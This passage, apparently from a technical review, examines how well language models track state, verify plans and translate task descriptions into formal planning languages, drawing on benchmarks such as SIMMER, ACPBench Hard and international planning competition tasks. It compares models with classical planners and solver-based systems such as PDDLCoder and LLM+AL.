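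| ProgPrompt (plan as a program) | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| Inner Monologue (feedback after each step) | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct (feedback after each step) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

State tracking reduced immediate failures by 61% but left latent ones unchanged. A model that records what it is holding and which cupboards are open can avoid grabbing an egg with a full hand. But its record can correctly include that the vegetables are on the board and still omit that the board is contaminated. State tracking helps only with the properties that the model records. The safety checks specify which properties matter, and they halved latent failures but had little effect on immediate ones.

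With the complete prompt, GPT-5.4 sometimes avoided a hazard by reordering the steps. In one task, its ordinary plan was to handle raw bacon and then touch bread and cheese with unwashed hands, and it left the stove on. With foresight, the model handled the bread and cheese before the bacon and turned the stove off before serving.

ReAct and Inner Monologue let the model act in the simulated kitchen and give it the result of each step. They almost eliminated immediate failures, because the model can try something else when the program rejects an impossible step. But the program doesn't reject a step that contaminates the salad. The researchers suggest that the extra actions a model takes while correcting itself create more chances for contamination. Choosing one action at a time may also make it harder to leave raw meat until last. They didn't test these explanations separately, but the result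 is a good reason not to treat a plan as safe just because every step succeeded.

Two other methods produced no usable plans. RAP, which searches through possible sequences of actions, found only two or three steps per task when about 25 were needed. LLM+P uses a language model to translate the task into PDDL for a planning program, and failed at the planning stage every time. The researchers attribute these failures to constraints that the translation couldn't express. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out constraints usually makes a planning problem easier to solve. Mistakes in the translation or the size of the tasks could also have stopped the planner.

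### What the kitchen rules and checklists contribute

An error-free plan in *SIMMER* must follow some unusual rules. The agent can hold only one object at a time, and the most common group of immediate failures involves physical limits like this one. The limit is in the prompt, so breaking it is a real mistake, but recipes are written for people with two hands. Opening a fridge that is already open also counts as a failure, though it would do no harm in a real kitchen. Eggs start out dirty, so a plan has to include washing them, but a cook with clean eggs would skip that step. The low share of error-free plans therefore doesn't mean that 83% or more of the meals would have gone wrong.

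When a precondition fails, the program in the published pseudocode records the failure and then applies the action's effects anyway. This lets it check the whole plan, but some of the latent failures it finds come after steps that would have stopped a real robot. GPT-5.4 had at least one immediate failure in 74 of its 100 plans, so many of its plans would not have reached the serving stage as written.

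The checklists probably explain much of the improvement in latent failures. The foresight prompt includes checks for using the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables without cleaning it, and for serving uncooked eggs, both of which the program penalises. Self-Refine also has a checklist, which covers raw meat, unwashed vegetables and appliances left on. Self-Refine reduced the share of GPT-5.4's plans with latent failures from 56% to 14%, compared with 17% for foresight. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was 16% with Self-Refine and 20% with foresight. Predicting consequences before each step was clearly better than reviewing a finished draft at preventing immediate failures, but not at preventing latent ones.

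More reasoning may have helped as well. For the foresight runs, the researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.6. Latent failures per plan fell by 69% and 72% in these two models, but only by 16% to 26% in the other four, whose reasoning settings stayed the same. The two groups also differ in ability, so this comparison can't show how much the extra reasoning contributed. The paper doesn't specify the reasoning effort used in the state-tracking runs. If it was also high, the state-tracking result would mean that more reasoning without a list of hazards had no effect on latent failures.

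Some of the reported numbers also disagree. The main results imply that foresight prevented 0.77 latent failures per plan in GPT-5.4, while the significance test gives an average reduction of 0.58. Either reduction is large compared with the uncertainty, but its exact size is unclear.

A hazard checklist can help make a meal safe, but it can't show whether a model would foresee an unlisted hazard. A better test would hold reasoning effort fixed and leave some of the scored hazards out of the prompt. For example, the prompt could warn about raw meat but not about an allergen that spreads on a shared knife. If asking the model to predict consequences also reduced failures on the unlisted hazards, that would be much stronger evidence that it had inferred the indirect effects itself.

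## Reasoning-trained models on projection and plan verification

The program in *SIMMER* found impossible steps by carrying out each plan in order. A language model that checks a plan without such a program has to do the same in text. For each step, it checks whether the action's preconditions hold in the current state, then projects the state that the action would produce. Models trained to reason at length should be good at this, and newer ones mostly are. The best-known scores come from 2024 models, though, and make the task look much harder than it is for newer models.

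### Checking a four-step plan

In the two-town example with the standard logistics fluents, a loaded parcel has no location of its own. Both trucks and the parcel start at A, and the goal is to have the parcel at B. The proposed plan has four steps, numbered from zero as in ACPBench Hard.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Load the parcel into truck 1 at A | Truck 1 at A, parcel at A | Yes | Truck 1 at A, truck 2 at A, parcel in truck 1 |
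| 1 | Drive truck 1 from A to B | Truck 1 at A | Yes | Truck 1 at B, truck 2 at A, parcel in truck 1 |
| 2 | Load the parcel into truck 2 at A | Truck 2 at A, parcel at A | No, the parcel is in truck 1 | None |
| 3 | Unload the parcel from truck 1 at B | Truck 1 at B, parcel in truck 1 | Not reached | None |

Step 2 is the first inapplicable action. To find it, the checker needs one fact that persisted (truck 2 is still at A) and one that changed (loading removed the parcel from A). A model that fails to record the removal will accept step 2. If it instead has the wrong location for truck 2, it will reject the step for the wrong reason, and would also reject a valid plan that used truck 2.

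*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) splits this work between two functions in the proof-checking language Lean. One tests whether each action is applicable when its turn comes, and the other carries out the actions without checking their preconditions. If only the second function were run on the four steps, step 2 would put the parcel in truck 2 without taking it out of truck 1, step 3 would unload it from truck 1 at B, and the goal would appear to hold. A checker that looks only at the final state can therefore accept an impossible plan.

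A checker can also verify a step without tracking the whole state. For step 2, it needs only the locations of the parcel and truck 2, and errors about the rest of the state would not affect the verdict.

### Scores on ACPBench Hard

Kokel and colleagues tested several reasoning-trained models on ACPBench Hard, along with ordinary models such as GPT-4o. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer open models and allowed much longer outputs. Each score below is the share of 130 questions answered correctly. The token limit for the last two models applies to their first response, which includes the reasoning.

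| Model | Token limit | Projection, one step | All applicable actions | First inapplicable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 1,000 | 78% | 25% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3 (no reasoning training) | 1,000 | 76% | 21% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,000 | 77% | 5% | 53% |
| o1-mini | 1,000 | 70% | 38% | 78% |
| o1-preview | 1,000 | 89% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 4,000 | 72% | 3% | 14% |
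| GPT OSS 120B | 4,000 | 79% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 16,384 | 78% | 35% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32,768 | 76% | 39% | 93% |

Projection was the easiest of the three tasks for most of the older models, and o1-preview did best on it. The model's mistakes included missing that stacking a block on another makes the top block clear, and that taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated. It also wrongly predicted that sending rock data to the lander would empty the rover's store and delete the fact that the rocks had been analysed.

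The invented effects are failures of persistence, since two facts that the action leaves alone disappeared. They may come from the ordinary meaning of the words, because sending something away often does empty the place where it was kept. The missed effect in Blocksworld is partly a matter of convention. The usual domain description counts a held block as not clear, so stacking it changes its status to clear, although most people would say that a held block already has nothing on top of it. A model that reasons from common sense about blocks can therefore miss this effect even if it represents the scene correctly.

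A model can verify a plan without projecting every step perfectly. At 78% accuracy per step, Gemma-4-12B would get through 12 steps without an error only about 5% of the time, yet it found the first inapplicable action in 93% of the plans. The same calculation at 89% per step gives about 25%, which is close to o1-preview's 26%, but the match is a coincidence because most of o1-preview's wrong answers were the off-by-one errors described earlier.

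One reason is that a model can miss an effect that no later precondition mentions and still find the right step. Another is that Kokel and colleagues made the questions by replacing one randomly chosen action in a working plan with an inapplicable one. The replacement may look out of place next to the steps around it, such as loading a car that the previous step has just loaded, and a model could notice this without following the whole plan.

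### Token limits and complete lists

Kokel and colleagues concluded that the moderate gain in accuracy from reasoning-trained models did not seem to justify their extra computation. They also reported that GPT OSS's higher token limit did not improve its results. The scores suggest, however, that token limits stopped some models before they had finished. GPT OSS 120B never produced a correct list of applicable actions, although it named an action that brought the goal one step closer 78% of the time. DeepSeek R1 scored lower than DeepSeek V3 on six of the eight tasks, even though its developers had made R1 by giving V3's base model reasoning training. Listing every applicable action takes a long search, so a limit would lower scores most on that task, where R1 scored 5% and V3 scored 21%.

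Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation for plan verification. Their two models did much better than any in the earlier test, including the far larger R1. But the higher limits may not fully explain the improvement. The models were also newer, and the worked examples in their prompts included step-by-step reasoning, which could also have shown them how to number the actions. On projection, the newer models did no better than GPT-4o and worse than o1-preview. Projecting a single step takes little reasoning, so the limit probably made little difference there.

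Models still scored low on listing applicable actions, even when their outputs were long. Exact-set scoring, which marks a whole list wrong for a single error, probably explains much of this. As the ferry example showed, a model can judge about 99% of single actions correctly and still get most complete lists wrong, so Qwen3.5-27B may understand preconditions well despite scoring 39%.

GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, provides a comparison on ActionReasoningBench. Handa and colleagues report that it answered 27% of the open questions about applicability correctly after one action, 34% after 10 and 42% after 19. The standard errors imply that these are 13 of 48, 15 of 44 and 20 of 48 answers. The rise from one action to 19 is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the labels for longer sequences are the least reliable, so these results don't establish that longer sequences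 are easier for GPT-4o. The questions also mix two tasks, listing all possible actions and finding the first impossible one, and the ACPBench Hard results suggest that these differ greatly in difficulty.

Every sequence in the verification task contains an inapplicable action, so a score of 93% doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a plan that works. A model that raised false alarms about good plans could still score highly, just as a model that always answered "drive" could do well on car-wash questions. To check its own plans, a model needs to both spot inapplicable actions and recognise plans that work.

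### The case that models can't plan

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others argued from 2022 onwards that language models cannot plan. Their main evidence was PlanBench, on which GPT-4's success rate fell almost to zero when the problems used different names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that by September 2024 the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, had reached 62.5% on ordinary Blocksworld but still did very badly on obfuscated versions.

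*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), by the same group, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, of which earlier models had solved only a few percent. The problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of two to 16 steps. On longer problems and problems with no solution, the researchers found the improvement "not general or robust". They also noted that o1's long reasoning costs more than running a planning program.

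A second argument was that models cannot reliably check plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that plans got worse when a model criticised its own attempts and better when a sound external program checked them. A sound checker never accepts a bad plan, and a complete one never rejects a good plan, so with a checker that is both, another attempt after a rejection can only help. An unreliable checker can send a good plan back for repair or accept a bad one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that models suggest plans and external checkers decide which to accept.

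*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in four older models without reasoning training. The researchers described 40 solvable tasks in English and checked the plans against a PDDL version hidden from the models. The best combination, GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting, solved 31. Across all models and prompts, 89% of the failed plans contained an inapplicable action. The researchers also let the models act one step at a time, with or without a second call to the same model to approve each action. An inapplicable action ended 67% of the runs without this check and 66% with it.

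That critic had no information that the first call lacked, which is one reason it might have missed the same errors. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that models contain useful information they don't use when judging answers. They gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers to ACPBench Hard questions and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 50% of the time on average, while linear probes of their internal vectors were right 66%. The probes reached 88% on projection. The averages include very small models and runs without reasoning. As with the car-wash prompts, the probes may also have picked up superficial differences in wording.

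### Gemini 3.1 Pro against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) challenges the view that models cannot plan. Its benchmark has 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. Each model received the PDDL files, example plans from two other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools. A plan counted only if the VAL program accepted it.

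The models were compared with three planning programs, each with 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. The best of these, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's track for finding good plans without having to prove them optimal. In the obfuscated version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
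|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
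| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. It solved 21 more Childsnack tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which would lead by 211 to 201 without that domain. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The models also ran only once, and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with meaningless names than with the original ones, which gives some idea of the random variation. The results are good evidence that the best models now compete with leading planners on these tasks, but weak evidence that Gemini is better overall. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

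The improvement over earlier models is far larger than this uncertainty. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Obfuscation also lowers scores much less than it used to. GPT-4.1 solved no obfuscated tasks, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were obfuscated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

Recognising the domains behind the random names can't explain most of Gemini's success. In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

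It used many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks, though, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may explain some of the remaining drop. Planning programs also need far less computing power. They can solve some of the tasks in seconds on a single processor, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

### What a long plan requires

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 for the elevator domain had 1,729. If errors were independent, a model would need to get 99.65% of its steps right to have an even chance of producing a valid 200-step plan, and 99.96% for a 1,729-step plan. Such accuracy seems hard to reconcile with mistakes in one projection out of five.

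Differences between models and testing conditions account for part of the conflict. DeepSeek R1 is the only model with results on both tests. On ACPBench Hard, it listed the applicable actions correctly 5% of the time and found the next useful action 36% of the time. With its default output length and PDDL input, it produced complete valid plans for 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, or 44%. Corrêa and colleagues may have used a later version of R1, but it seems unlikely that a model that could so rarely identify the possible actions would solve so many large tasks. The 1,000-token limit on ACPBench Hard is a more likely cause of R1's low scores there.

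Planning also requires a model to track fewer facts than describing the whole state does. A plan's validity depends only on the preconditions of its actions and on the goal, so a model can be wrong about every other fact and still produce a valid plan. In the two-town example, a model that wrongly thinks truck 2 is at B can still correctly plan to deliver the parcel with truck 1. But it would get a question about the whole state wrong, and its list of applicable actions would omit driving truck 2 away from A. A planner can also avoid actions whose preconditions it is unsure about, while a verifier has to check the actions it is given.

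A repetitive strategy further reduces how much the model has to track. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. It can read the order for taking towers apart from the starting state and the order for building from the goal, so it only has to track how far it has got in each. Each block takes at most four actions (off its tower, onto the table, up again and onto its new tower). The plan is longer than necessary, but Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan. Similarly, an elevator can take passengers one at a time, so the model only has to track which floor the elevator is on and who is still waiting.

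This fits Corrêa and colleagues' observation that models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Sokoban is different because a box pushed against a wall may be stuck there, so the order of moves and the positions of the other boxes matter. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Rovers is one exception to the pattern. It also contains many similar jobs, but Gemini solved only about half as many tasks there as the planner did.

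Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. A researcher could stop a model partway through one of its own valid plans and ask about facts that the remaining steps depend on and facts that they don't. If the model is tracking only what the plan needs, it should do much better on the first kind.

### Sliding tiles without tools

The 8-puzzle has no comparable shortcut. Eight numbered tiles and a blank fill a three-by-three grid, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. Every move changes which moves are possible next, so one mistake about the board can invalidate the rest of the solution. Each move also swaps a tile with the blank, so the puzzle resembles the object shuffles that are hard for a transformer to follow without written steps.

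*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested four models on 50 random puzzles without letting them run code. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% when given only the rules and 30% (95% confidence interval about 19% to 44%) when the prompt included worked examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one of the three prompts and none under the other two. Its main problem was making invalid moves.

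GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when it had up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid board. The new prompt identified the error and gave the length of the shortest solution. This supports the argument for external checking, because the program both detected the mistake and restored the correct state. But the puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and the solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

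Schepanowski and Ling then tried to separate planning from state tracking. At each turn, a program gave the model the current board, the valid moves and its previous move, and the model chose one move. None of the four models solved any puzzles. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier board. The researchers conclude that models plan badly even when they don't have to track the state.

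The design allows another explanation. Each choice was a separate call, and the prompt contained only the latest board and one previous move. A model that had worked out a complete solution on one turn would have had to find it again on the next, and it could not see which earlier boards to avoid. In the first experiment, it could write out a whole solution in a single response. With the move validator, the model therefore no longer had to track the board, but it also lost the record of its plan. Repeating the test with the full history and the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt would show which change hurt performance.

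### Showing that no plan exists

One valid plan shows that a problem is solvable, but showing that it is unsolvable means ruling out every possible plan, and models are much worse at this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in tests by Valmeekam and colleagues. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran their own tests without interaction, the four older models recognised an unsolvable task in 22 of 240 attempts, and 13 of those were on a single task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. The models almost never made the opposite mistake of giving up on a solvable task.

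Huang and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. When asked to name an action that would never become possible, or to say that there was none, Qwen3.5-27B was right only 7% of the time. It scored 57% on the corresponding questions about facts, and 70% when given a complete list of the facts that could become true. Across the models they tested, larger size and written reasoning improved projection, applicability and plan verification together, but helped little on questions about what can never happen.

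They tested no proprietary models, and no published study seems to report results on these tasks for the leading models of late 2026. Corrêa and colleagues' test doesn't answer the question either, because it counts only the valid plans a model finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, but its score doesn't show how often it recognised the failure.

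## Translating descriptions into formal languages for a solver

Corrêa and colleagues gave language models and planning programs the same ready-made PDDL files. A planning program needs such files, but someone who describes a task in ordinary English doesn't have them. Since 2023, researchers have had language models translate the English into a formal description, which a solver (a planning program or a logic engine) uses to work out which actions are possible and what state each one produces. The model no longer has to copy unchanged facts from state to state, but it does have to write the rules correctly.

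### From a sentence to a plan

Suppose a description of the two-town example includes the sentence "A truck can drive from the town it is in to another town." In PDDL this becomes

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - town)
  :precondition (at ?t ?from)
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to)
               (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, so this one entry covers every truck and every pair of towns. The precondition and effects are those of the earlier STRIPS version, with *not* marking the fact to delete. The domain file also needs actions for loading and unloading, and a separate problem file lists the objects, the starting state (both trucks and the parcel at A) and the goal (the parcel at B). From the two files, a planner can produce the plan

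```
load parcel truck1 A
drive truck1 A B
unload parcel truck1 B
```

If someone then asks where truck 2 is, the answer is A, because no action in the plan deleted that fact.

As is usual, this version gives a loaded parcel no location of its own. If the parcel must always have a location, the translator has to add a conditional effect to *drive* and to every other action that moves a truck, such as towing.

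An action language allows the translator to write the law about parcels once. BC+, which Joseph Babb and Joohyung Lee introduced in 2015, is one of the newer ones. Without the lists of trucks, parcels and towns, the driving part of the domain is

```
loc(thing) :: inertialFluent(town);
in(parcel, truck) :: inertialFluent(boolean);
drive(truck, town) :: exogenousAction.

drive(T, L) causes loc(T) = L.
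nonexecutable drive(T, L) if loc(T) = L.
caused loc(P) = L if in(P, T) & loc(T) = L.
```

The first line says that every truck and parcel has a location and keeps it unless something changes it. The last line is a static causal law, and it covers the parcel's indirect change of location. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, defines a static causal law as a relationship between fluents that holds in every state. When truck 1 drives to B, the solver derives the truck's new location from the *causes* line and the parcel's from the static law. Like McCain and Turner's rules, the law works in only one direction, so the solver never infers that the parcel fell out at A. If a towing action were added, it would need no extra line about parcels because the static law would already cover them.

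In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) argue that PDDL is poorly suited to state constraints, indirect effects and defaults. This criticism is fair for basic PDDL, but later versions have derived predicates, which could define a loaded parcel's location from the truck's. Many planners don't support derived predicates, however.

### What the solver guarantees

A correct solver applies persistence and every written law without error, however long the plan is. In any plan it returns, each action's written preconditions hold when that action is taken, and the written goal holds at the end. If it searches every possibility and finds no plan, the description allows none.

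The guarantee doesn't cover anything the translator left out. If there is no rule about tyres, the solver will use a truck with a flat tyre whenever that truck fits the plan. If the static law is missing, the parcel stays at A after every drive. An invented precondition can make a possible delivery look impossible. Declaring a fluent inertial can also be a mistake, since the solver will then infer that a parked car is still in its place a month later.

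A model that reasons in text might account for the parcel in one answer but not in the next, while a solver with a faulty description makes the same error every time. The solver's error is easier to repair, because correcting one line of the description corrects every answer.

### Early systems and their human helpers

The best-known early system is LLM+P, which Bo Liu and others published in 2023. As Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, describe it, the model received a finished domain file with a matching example and wrote only the problem file. A person had therefore already supplied all the preconditions and effects. (This is the system that failed on every task in *SIMMER*.)

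Translation into a fixed domain can now be fairly reliable. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. Every model got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. A goal refers to facts that the domain already defines, so this task doesn't test whether a model can detect a missing rule.

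A problem file can be valid PDDL and still describe the wrong problem. If the goal is to get a parcel to B and a model mistakenly writes that the parcel starts there, the file parses, and the planner correctly reports that there is nothing to do. Comparing the file's text with a reference doesn't solve this, because two files can state the same problem in different ways. The Planetarium benchmark therefore tests whether the model's file and the reference describe the same problem. Laule and colleagues note that it covers only three classic domains and assumes the domain file is given.

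In 2023, Lin Guan and others had GPT-4 translate descriptions of actions into PDDL. According to Ishay and Lee, PDDL experts had to correct many of the translations because the errors affected how the planner could use them.

Ishay and Lee's own system, LLM+AL, uses BC+. The language model, o1-preview, first names the objects, fluents and actions. It then writes the relevant knowledge in English, including things the puzzle doesn't state, such as that crossing the river changes where the boat is. Next it turns each statement into a BC+ rule. Finally it revises the program, using the solver's error messages and the results of small test questions that it writes itself. One of these questions is whether two missionaries and a cannibal can cross together in a boat that holds two, and the solver should find that they can't.

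The main test was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. Ishay and Lee used the basic puzzle and 16 variations that McCarthy had proposed in 1998 to test how easily a new fact can be added to a formal description, such as that only one missionary and one cannibal can row. LLM+AL solved seven of the 17 without manual corrections, and its programs for the other ten needed an average of 3.1 corrections each. On its own, o1-preview also solved seven. Of 13 other puzzles, LLM+AL solved eight and o1-preview solved five.

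Ishay and Lee think the main advantage of the programs is how well they can be corrected. They also tried 50 rounds of correction with ChatGPT-4, telling it which parts of its answers were wrong, but this did not help. The comparison is uneven because a person rewrote the faulty BC+ lines but only pointed out ChatGPT-4's errors, and because ChatGPT-4 was a weaker model than the one used in LLM+AL.

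The final programs contained 25 errors in their rules. Twelve rules were missing, eight misrepresented something in the puzzle, and five imposed conditions that the puzzle didn't contain, such as a ban on both rowers being in the boat at once. Revision cut errors in the declarations from 32 to 12, but errors in the rules only from 31 to 25, with missing rules falling from 16 to 12. A missing rule is harder to catch than an undeclared name because it produces no error message, and a model that has left out a rule is unlikely to write a test for it.

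The solver was more useful on the three variations that have no solution. o1-preview correctly classified all three as unsolvable, but it also classified five solvable puzzles that way. LLM+AL ruled out every plan up to a fixed length for two of the three, and did the same for the third after two corrections.

### Writing the whole domain

Newer systems are designed to work without the human editor. In Laule and colleagues' test, the model receives a short description of a domain, the names of the actions and their essential parameters, the objects, the starting state and the goal. It has to work out the fluents, preconditions and effects. Their system, PDDLCoder, lets the model edit its PDDL files for up to 50 rounds with a syntax checker, a planner and a critic. The critic is another call to the language model. It is given the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and checks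 for steps that couldn't work. A separate simulator then runs the final plan.

The test has 106 problems in four domains not used in earlier development. All results below are for DeepSeek v4 Flash, run once per problem.

| Method | Elevator (20) | Hanoi (20) | Ring and Peg (30) | Satellite (36) | All (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 18 | 15 | 28 | 34 | 95 (89.6%) |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 18 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 73 (68.9%) |
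| Direct planning, step by step | 18 | 12 | 29 | 20 | 79 (74.5%) |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translator | 14 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 48 (45.3%) |

PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than direct planning, but 14 of those came from Satellite. Its lead reflects extra attempts as well as the solver, because it had many more chances to correct itself. On average, it read about 173,000 tokens and wrote 33,000 per problem, while direct planning read 2,500 and wrote 7,400.

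In Ring and Peg, a domain that Laule and colleagues created for the test, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The arm can't take a ring that has another ring on top of it, but the description doesn't mention this precondition. Without the critic, PDDLCoder solved only 12 of the 30 problems. Across all four domains, that version wrote valid PDDL and found a plan that then failed in the simulator in 28 cases, compared with nine when the critic was used. The solver can't detect this kind of failure, because the plan follows from the rules it was given.

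Direct planning solved 29 of the Ring and Peg problems without a solver. One likely reason is that a model planning for itself can take the top ring first, as people do, without stating the rule. A solver searches for any sequence the written rules allow, and the shortest may include a move that a missing rule should have forbidden. A model translating for a solver therefore has to write rules that exclude every bad plan, when planning directly would only require it to produce one good plan.

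The method also depends heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31B solved 65 problems with PDDLCoder and gpt-oss-120b solved 56, but GLM 4.7 Flash solved one and Llama 4 Scout none, mostly because these two couldn't write valid PDDL. Small models also struggle with the content of the rules. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two models with seven billion parameters on the preconditions and effects of household actions. Their F1 scores were 6% and 16%, and voting over five attempts raised these to 42% and 44%. Even then, the models found only 30% and 36% of the correct preconditions and effects.

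*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) reports that another system that generates a domain and then refines it solved more problems than earlier methods across ten domains. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) proposes feedback from known plans and from landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. If a working plan fails in the generated domain, the domain must contain a mistake, such as an invented precondition or a missing effect. A working plan can't expose a missing precondition, because the plan still works when that precondition is left out. A landmark sometimes can, because if the domain allows a plan that skips the landmark, the domain's rules are too loose.

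### Fixed rules or the model's own

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates writing rules from using them. Its questions are about stories in which people move objects and talk, and the answers depend on what each person has seen or heard. The researchers wrote a small PDDL domain with seven actions, such as *open*, *grab* and *tell*. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translates each story into a starting state and a list of actions. A program carries out the actions, and GPT-4o answers the question from the resulting record of states. In one variation, the program doesn't run, so GPT-4o sees only the list of actions. In another, GPT-4o also writes the domain.

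| Version, with GPT-4o | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning on the story | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o writes the domain | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Fixed domain, program doesn't run | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Fixed domain, program runs | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 78.5% for the last score.) Running the program raised accuracy by about 5 to 11 points, but having GPT-4o write the domain lowered it by 10 to 13 points, which more than cancelled the gain. The model was therefore unreliable when it had to write the transition rules itself. The evidence that writing rules is harder than using fixed ones without a program is weaker, because the two versions differ by less than a point on MuMa-ToM. The researchers also designed their domain around the kinds of event in these benchmarks, an advantage people don't have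 with a new task.

Translation errors can still occur when the rules are fixed. GPT-4o once labelled a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of an object. The precondition for opening it failed, so the program skipped that action and later ones. GPT-4o then answered from a record in which nobody had looked inside any cabinet.

### Programs as descriptions of the world

Ordinary code can serve the same purpose as PDDL. In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini describe a simulated theme park in code. Each precondition function checks one reason an action might be impossible. Action functions return the changes an action makes, and a dynamic function returns changes that happen anyway, such as paying wages. Everything else keeps its value. A separate probabilistic model handles chance outcomes, such as how many guests arrive.

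The language model writes the first version of the code from the park's documentation and then improves it using recorded play. If an action failed when the code predicted success, a precondition is missing, and if it succeeded when the code predicted failure, some precondition is too strict. The model proposes several repairs, each of which adds, removes or replaces one precondition function, and the system keeps a repair only if it also improves predictions on other recorded steps. The repairs raised the code's accuracy at predicting whether an action would succeed from 85.9% to 94.5%. This is a practical but partial answer to the qualification problem, because failures reveal preconditions that nobody wrote down, but only for obstacles that occurred in the recordings.

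Players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games, see a coloured grid and get no documentation, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) let coding agents write a Python program that models each game. Its four functions set up a level's state, apply an action, draw the resulting grid and determine whether the level is won or lost. The system replays past actions through the program to check the program's predictions, and a planner can use the program to search for a winning sequence of actions.

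A solver's proof that no plan exists can help find a mistake in the description. In GPT-5.6 Sol's program for one game, every piston extended downwards. A search of all 6,888 states the program could reach found no way to win. Since the level had to be winnable, a rule was probably wrong. The agent guessed that pistons extend away from the surface they are attached to, tested this with moves that would be useful anyway, and finished in 45 actions, against a human baseline of 132.

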